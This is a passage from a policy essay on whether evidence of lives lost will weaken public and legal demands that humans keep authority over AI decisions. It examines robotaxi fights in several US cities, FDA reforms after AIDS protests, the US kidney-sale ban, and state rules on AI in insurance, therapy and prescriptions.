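This design can separate objections that a single question mixes together. Somebody who rejects an AI judge that acts alone at every level, but would accept one that a human can overrule, wants a human to have the final say but doesn't object to AI as such. If more people refuse improvements in cost than in safety, that would fit Tetlock's account of taboo trade-offs. Somebody who would accept an AI judge if it were 20% better has an ordinary preference, however strongly they word it.

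The experiment also includes a real donation, set at $100 by default, to an organisation that campaigns against the AI in question. Participants can leave the donation unchanged and stand to earn a bonus of 75 cents, raise or lower it by $50 for a bonus of 50 cents, or cancel or double it for no bonus. An opponent who doubles the donation therefore gives up a possible 75 cents for the principle.

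However, the price is very low. Only one randomly selected participant's choice counts, so with 1,500 people the expected cost of doubling the donation is a twentieth of a cent. Many people with mild opinions would pay that. The money also comes from the participant, whereas a ban on safer machines harms other people, sometimes fatally. No survey can ethically reproduce that choice, but researchers could come closer by letting people decide how to split a donation between a road-safety charity and a campaign for human drivers.

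### What a ride in a driverless car can change

Driverless cars provide behavioural evidence on a much larger scale. By November 2026 people were taking more than half a million Waymo rides a week. Passengers who choose a driverless taxi when they could call a human driver evidently don't hold human driving as a protected value, at least for their own journeys. The rides aren't evidence about the people who don't take them, since some may object on principle and others may just live where Waymo doesn't operate.

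General opinion about AI is weak evidence of whether the demand for human decision-makers is a protected value. A September 2025 Pew Research Center report, cited in *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), found that most Americans see a role for AI in daily life but that they are more concerned than excited about its spread. Most also want more control, but they might mean a ban on machine decisions, a right to ask for a human, or just a button that stops a self-driving car.

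*What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* also proposes comparing people who have experience of an AI application with people who don't, to see how opinion might change as the technology spreads. For driverless cars, that comparison could be badly misleading, because people who already trust the cars are more likely to ride in them.

In a hypothetical city of 1,000 people, 300 trust driverless cars and 700 do not. A ride is taken by 200 of those who trust the cars and 20 of those who don't, and it changes nobody's mind. Trust is then 91% among riders (200 of 220) and 13% among non-riders (100 of 780). A survey would find this gap of 78 percentage points even though riding had no effect on trust.

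A researcher could avoid this by offering free rides to a random half of a group and later asking everyone for their opinion, including those who turned the ride down. Any difference between the halves would come from the offer. The refusals would also be useful, because somebody who declines out of fear might accept after a friend has tried it, while somebody who objects to machines making decisions would have no reason to.

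Even if rides win people over, passengers learn very little about safety from them. According to Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about one serious crash every 4.7 million miles on the same streets. A car as dangerous as a human driver would therefore have one about once in 940,000 five-mile rides, and a car ten times as dangerous would have one about once in 94,000. Nearly every passenger in either car would arrive safely and come away reassured. Passengers can see that the car brakes smoothly and stops for pedestrians, but the evidence about deaths has to come from millions of other people's rides.

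## Would publicising the deaths end the special status of human authority?

Passengers learn almost nothing about deaths by taking a ride, so advocates who want deaths to change people's minds have to publicise them. If a count of deaths led voters to see a tragic trade-off instead of a taboo one, many might compromise, as some people did in laboratory studies. Requirements for human decision-makers would then end one after another as the counts were published, and people would come to treat human authority as an ordinary preference.

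One difficulty is that no campaign can name the people saved, because they are statistical victims. In July 2026 Veronique de Rugy tried to get around this in Reason by describing a woman in Los Angeles who gets home safely because of driverless cars, but had to add, "You'll never learn her name." Omission bias also makes it safer for a mayor's career to keep the cars out than to let in one that might kill somebody.

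Listeners may also ask who is paying for the publicity. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) describes a group with several former officials that launched in New York in September with Waymo's backing and uses the language of traffic safety. *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that the two companies together spent that amount lobbying the state in the first half of 2026. But $12.7 million of it came from an Uber-backed group that wanted changes to car insurance, so the total is a poor measure of lobbying on robotaxis.

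Opponents have interests too. De Rugy cites a count by Brian Chau, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for the Future. In his count, labour unions made up 78% of the organisations opposing driverless cars and supplied close to 70% of the money. Chau concedes that these measures are imperfect.

### AIDS patients and the drug regulator

The best precedent for the prediction is American drug approval. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove to the Food and Drug Administration that new drugs were effective as well as safe. By the 1970s critics were arguing that the resulting delays killed people. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that practolol, a heart drug on sale in Britain, could save 10,000 Americans a year. Congress kept the requirement anyway. Practolol turned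 out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use.

AIDS made the victims of the delay visible. In October 1988 about a thousand people from ACT UP, a protest group then a year and a half old, besieged the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Some lay on the ground with cardboard tombstones on which they blamed the agency for their deaths. Many of the protesters had AIDS or had friends dying of it. The agency changed its rules four times in less than six years.

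| Date | Change | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| May 1987 | Treatment use of experimental drugs | Doctors could give seriously ill patients a promising drug before approval |
| October 1988 | Faster development | The FDA could approve drugs for life-threatening diseases after two stages of human trials instead of the usual three |
| April 1992 | Parallel track | People with AIDS who could not join a trial could get the drug outside it |
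| December 1992 | Accelerated approval | The FDA could rely on an early sign of benefit, such as a blood test, if the company confirmed the benefit later |

The protests only partly explain these changes. The FDA proposed the 1987 rule in the same month ACT UP formed, and had published an earlier version in 1983. Vice President George Bush, who led a task force on cutting regulation, had asked for the 1988 rule before the demonstration. Activists more clearly influenced the parallel track, which they promoted and which Anthony Fauci, the government's leading AIDS researcher, took up in 1989.

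Drug companies wanted faster approval as well, and a 1992 law let the FDA charge them fees and hire hundreds of reviewers. The median approval time for ordinary new drugs then fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. As with disability claims, much of the delay had come from a shortage of staff.

The activists had two advantages that advocates of driverless cars lack. The victims could speak for themselves, and they were asking to take the risk of an unproven drug on their own behalf. The FDA's rules existed to protect patients, so both sides were arguing about how to protect lives. Officials could relax the rules without giving up any value they held sacred, which makes the episode weaker evidence about values than it first appears.

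The FDA also kept its authority. The new rules applied only to serious diseases, and the FDA could still refuse a drug. Some activists came to want more caution. In 1993 a large trial found that AZT, the first AIDS drug, gave no lasting benefit to people who took it before they had symptoms. The next year the Treatment Action Group, which former ACT UP members had founded, urged the FDA to require a larger trial before approving another drug, saquinavir.

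### Forty years of the kidney ban

Payment for kidneys is a harder test, because some people oppose it however many lives it would save. Congress banned the sale of organs in 1984, after a Virginia doctor announced a plan to broker kidneys from living sellers. The penalty is up to five years in prison. Nearly every other country bans payment too, and the World Health Organization's guiding principles oppose it. The exception people usually cite is Iran, which has allowed regulated payments to living donors since 1988.

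It is public knowledge that about 90,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney and that thousands die each year before they get one. Unlike the people driverless cars would save, these patients are all named on a waiting list, although nobody can say which of them would have received a paid donor's kidney.

Public opinion doesn't seem to be the main obstacle either. In the 2019 survey by Elias and colleagues, a majority either already supported payment or would support it if the gain were large enough. That majority has not changed the law, perhaps because few voters choose a candidate based on kidney policy, while medical bodies that oppose payment care about it a great deal. Paid donors would also be healthy and often poorer people taking a risk for someone else, whereas the AIDS activists were asking to take a risk for themselves.

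Advocates now publicise the deaths in the name of a bill, the End Kidney Deaths Act, which its sponsors reintroduced in Congress in 2025. It would give people who donate a kidney to a stranger a tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years. Because the government would pay, rich patients could not buy their way to a transplant, and spreading the money over five years makes the offer less tempting to someone desperate for cash. These features address the fairness objections people raised in the experiments.

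So far the ban on paying for organs has loosened only slightly. In 2011 a federal appeals court allowed payment for bone-marrow cells that doctors collect from the bloodstream. Since 2020 a federal programme has been able to reimburse living donors for lost wages and child care. Apart from dialysis companies, hardly anyone's income depends on the ban, so its survival is fairly good evidence that people can hold to a protected value for decades despite a well-known death toll.

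### Boston, New York and Minneapolis

The dispute over automated cars is harder to interpret because the drivers they would replace have a great deal of income at stake. It began in earnest at a four-hour hearing of the Boston City Council in July 2025. Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis* reports that Councillor Enrique Pepén's main concern was "the loss of jobs and livelihoods". The next day, Councillor Erin Murphy announced a proposal to require a "human safety operator" in every automated car.

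City officials talked more about safety. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Boston's chief of streets, said Waymo had not shown it could operate in a place like Boston, according to GBH's *Driverless cars run into resistance at Boston City Council* (2025). A Waymo manager admitted the company had not yet vetted its cars for snow. Both are practical concerns that testing could address.

As of October, the proposal would have barred the cars until the city had studied their effect on ride-share drivers' jobs, and required a human operator after that, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A rule meant mainly to prevent crashes would more likely start with a study of crashes.

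Cristantiello (2025), in *‘Attack on our way of life’*, reports that the state branch of Mothers Against Drunk Driving supported the cars at that month's hearing because they could prevent deaths. But a paramedic said that cars that froze in place could kill people by delaying an ambulance. The councillors didn't vote, and nine months later Boston was still trying to pass rules.

Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, reports that the governor of Massachusetts dropped a provision that would have legalised driverless taxis after a union representing more than 70,000 drivers objected.

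In January 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting cities other than New York City opt into driverless taxi pilots. She withdrew the plan on February 19, and a spokesperson said "the support was not there", according to Streetsblog Empire State's *Gov. Hochul Just Says ‘Way-No’ to Driverless Cabs* (2026). The head of the Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber supports, called driverless cars a threat to "safety, livelihoods, and the local economy". State law still requires a trained person behind the wheel (6sqft, *Hochul nixes robotaxis outside NYC*). New York City's trial of eight Waymo cars ended on March 31 (Zipper, *Cities Like NYC Shouldn’t Fall For Robotaxi Hype*, 2026).

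That summer New York also had a small test of how an opponent responds to evidence. In July a Hunter College team under Sam Schwartz, a former city traffic commissioner, reported that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's taxis and other hired cars. Waymo pointed out serious flaws, and the team retracted the report. The revised version found that Waymo's cars had 62% fewer injury crashes and 87% fewer crashes with serious injury or death. This comparison is closer to what a law on hired cars needs than Waymo's own benchmark is, although Waymo's results come from other cities.

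*War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report* (Nessen, 2026) reports that Schwartz conceded the cars were perhaps not as bad as the team had made out, "but there's still problems". In August Schwartz had published a co-written novel about terrorists who hijack automated cars and kill thousands. That danger is worth taking seriously, and a low crash rate can't rule it out, so someone who moves from objecting about crashes to objecting about hijacking can accept the new figures and still oppose the cars.

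Minneapolis went furthest towards requiring a person in the car. Four council members proposed an ordinance that would put a licensed driver, paid at least the minimum wage, within reach of the steering and brakes (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*). The sponsors cited safety and drivers' jobs (MPR News, 2026, *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions*). Councillor Jamal Osman added that drivers spend their earnings locally, while money spent on Waymo goes "back to Silicon Valley".

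The council held a public hearing on September 22 and passed the ordinance on October 1. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. On October 15, supporters got seven of the nine votes needed to override the veto, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026), and promised to try again.

Before the vote, MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026) reported that Frey's office had called the ordinance a "back door ban" that would tempt the state to overrule the city. Neither complaint is about deaths. A person at the wheel wouldn't necessarily make the car more dangerous, but paying that person removes much of the reason to run driverless taxis. The ordinance could therefore lead to more deaths mainly by keeping the company away, so that people keep riding with human drivers.

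### Jobs, safety or a principle

Opponents mentioned jobs in all three cities, and safety almost as often. Statements of principle were rarer, and most led back to practical concerns. In Boston, councillor Julia Mejia objected to the company calling its software a "driver" and said that the cars let people "choose to not support humans", but went on to talk about the competition drivers would face. Alfred Potter, a ride-share driver, warned the council about losing "human care" and described finding a place for a 90-year-old passenger to relieve himself on the way home from hospital. The loss he described is real, but it is a loss of help for passengers, which somebody other than a driver could provide.

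Two statements come closer to a protected value. A Teamsters representative told Washington state legislators that automated vehicles should keep a human operator "regardless of the automation level". In Portland, Oregon, councillor Sameer Kanal wanted a rule that "all vehicles require a human driver" (Pickar, 2026, *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis*). Both positions are unconditional, but the Teamster represents drivers, and people can support an unconditional rule for ordinary reasons. Kanal's colleague Mitch Green wanted companies to pay large fees to retrain drivers, which implies that money can repair the harm.

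When people oppose automation to protect their jobs, their opposition is weak evidence of sacred values. A driver who opposes robotaxis for fear of being unable to pay the rent might accept them in return for a secure income, but publicising deaths doesn't provide one.

Publicising the deaths may make the argument less honest. Few politicians would say openly that some people should die so that others can keep their jobs, because that would be a taboo trade-off too. An opponent who cares mainly about jobs therefore has a reason to dispute the safety figures. PJ Vogt, a podcast host who covered the Boston hearings, said in GBH's *What will it take for driverless taxis to come to Boston* (2026) that opponents weren't fully engaging with the safety data and that Waymo wasn't really engaging with job losses.

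Washington, D.C. may soon provide a better test. According to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026), a revised bill there would pair driverless taxis with a right for ride-share drivers to organise, and cap each company at 200 cars. If unions accept such a deal, their objection was open to bargaining. If drivers had secure incomes and still insisted on a person in every car, a protected value would better explain their objection.

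Compensation would be expensive, however. People in Massachusetts take about 91 million ride-share trips a year. A fee of $1 a trip would raise $1,300 a year for each of the 70,000 drivers in the union, which is far too little to live on.

The publicity has had no obvious effect on these decisions so far. Hochul withdrew the plan two months after Slotkin's essay appeared, and the Minneapolis council passed its ordinance five months after the clinicians criticised Minnesota in their letter. *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that a bill for a pilot programme in Illinois had also stalled by November as drivers warned of lost jobs. Still, the campaign is less than a year old, and many voters may never have heard of it.

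Driverless cars have spread mostly because state governments allowed them. Pickar counts more than 16 states that have taken this decision away from their cities, and reports that none of the 12 American cities with robotaxis in July 2026 had the power to regulate them. A law like this can end a requirement for human decision-makers even if the people who hold human control sacred don't change their minds.

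### What states reserve for clinicians

Since January 2025, California has required health insurers to have a doctor or another qualified clinician make any decision to refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas and Arizona passed similar laws later that year. Insurers can still use software to approve care.

These laws require a human to review denials, which insurers gain from. They lead to few deaths, because patients whose treatment the software approves don't have to wait for a reviewer. A legislator could support them purely out of distrust of insurers, without holding human judgement sacred.

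Illinois went further in August 2025 and banned AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions, though therapists may still use it for office work. The law makes no exception for a system that proves better than a therapist, or for people who can't find a therapist, so it seems to express a protected value more than the insurance laws do. But it also protects therapists' jobs, so the motive is unclear, as it is with the rules about drivers.

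Utah has taken the opposite approach. In January 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic illnesses, without a doctor approving each one. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and leaves out painkillers with a risk of abuse, stimulants for attention disorders, and injections. Under the plan, doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system worked alone.

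Renewals are a cautious place to start because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and a patient can become seriously ill if a prescription lapses. But the system could miss a new symptom that a doctor would have asked about. Checking 250 renewals also won't reveal a fatal error that happens once in 10,000, so the state would have to keep checking a sample for much longer to find it.

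In 2018, the FDA had already allowed AI to detect diabetic eye disease without a specialist. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs wherever a state authorised it and the FDA had cleared the system. Neither the eye test nor the Utah pilot needed a public campaign about deaths. Officials approved one narrow task at a time, on conditions they could later tighten.

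### General collapse, gradual retreat or a narrower rule

The publicity could help persuade people who accept driverless taxis that human authority has no special claim anywhere. The best evidence for this is De Mello and colleagues' finding that one attitude seems to lie behind objections to many uses of AI. If that attitude weakened, all the objections might weaken too. Experience could also contribute. Vogt said that the first ride in a driverless car felt "insanely risky" and the second "insanely normal".

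Most other evidence suggests that the special status of human authority would not collapse across the board. When Baron and Leshner challenged people on one protected value, they did not relax their others. Arizona and Texas have had driverless taxis for years, yet both passed laws that stop insurers from leaving medical refusals to software.

There is much more evidence for a field-by-field retreat from human authority, which has already happened for taxis in several states, for one eye test and for some prescriptions in Utah. The two histories also fit this pattern, since drug approval became faster mainly for serious diseases and the kidney law gained exceptions but kept its ban.

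Governments don't seem to relax requirements for human decision-makers first where they cause the most deaths. The best evidence that such a requirement causes deaths comes from driving, where opposition to removing it is also among the best organised. Utah relaxed its requirement for prescription renewals, though nobody has a comparable count of lives saved there. Governments seem to drop requirements first where the task is narrow, officials can reverse the decision, and no large group loses its income. Publicising the deaths will probably help most where legislators are sincerely unsure about safety and have little to fear from a union.

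The retreat might eventually stop at a narrower rule that keeps humans in charge only of punishment, killing and coercive decisions by government. The reasons for a human decision are strongest in those fields, and surveys show strong resistance to machines as hearing officers or as judges of life and death. For benefits, such a rule would have to treat approvals differently from refusals, and the insurance laws show that legislators can do this.

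However, the requirements in force don't match that list well. They cover taxis and therapy, while courts in some states already use risk scores in sentencing and bail. Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands automated accusations against their citizens before the public understood what was happening. A narrower rule is therefore unlikely to appear just because the other requirements are dropped. Legislators would have to write it, probably against the wishes of agencies that want to save money.

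A gradual retreat is the most likely of the three outcomes over the next decade, and general collapse is the least likely. The retreat could be very uneven. A city that values its drivers' jobs might keep a person in every taxi long after its council accepts the safety figures, even if nobody there considers human control sacred.
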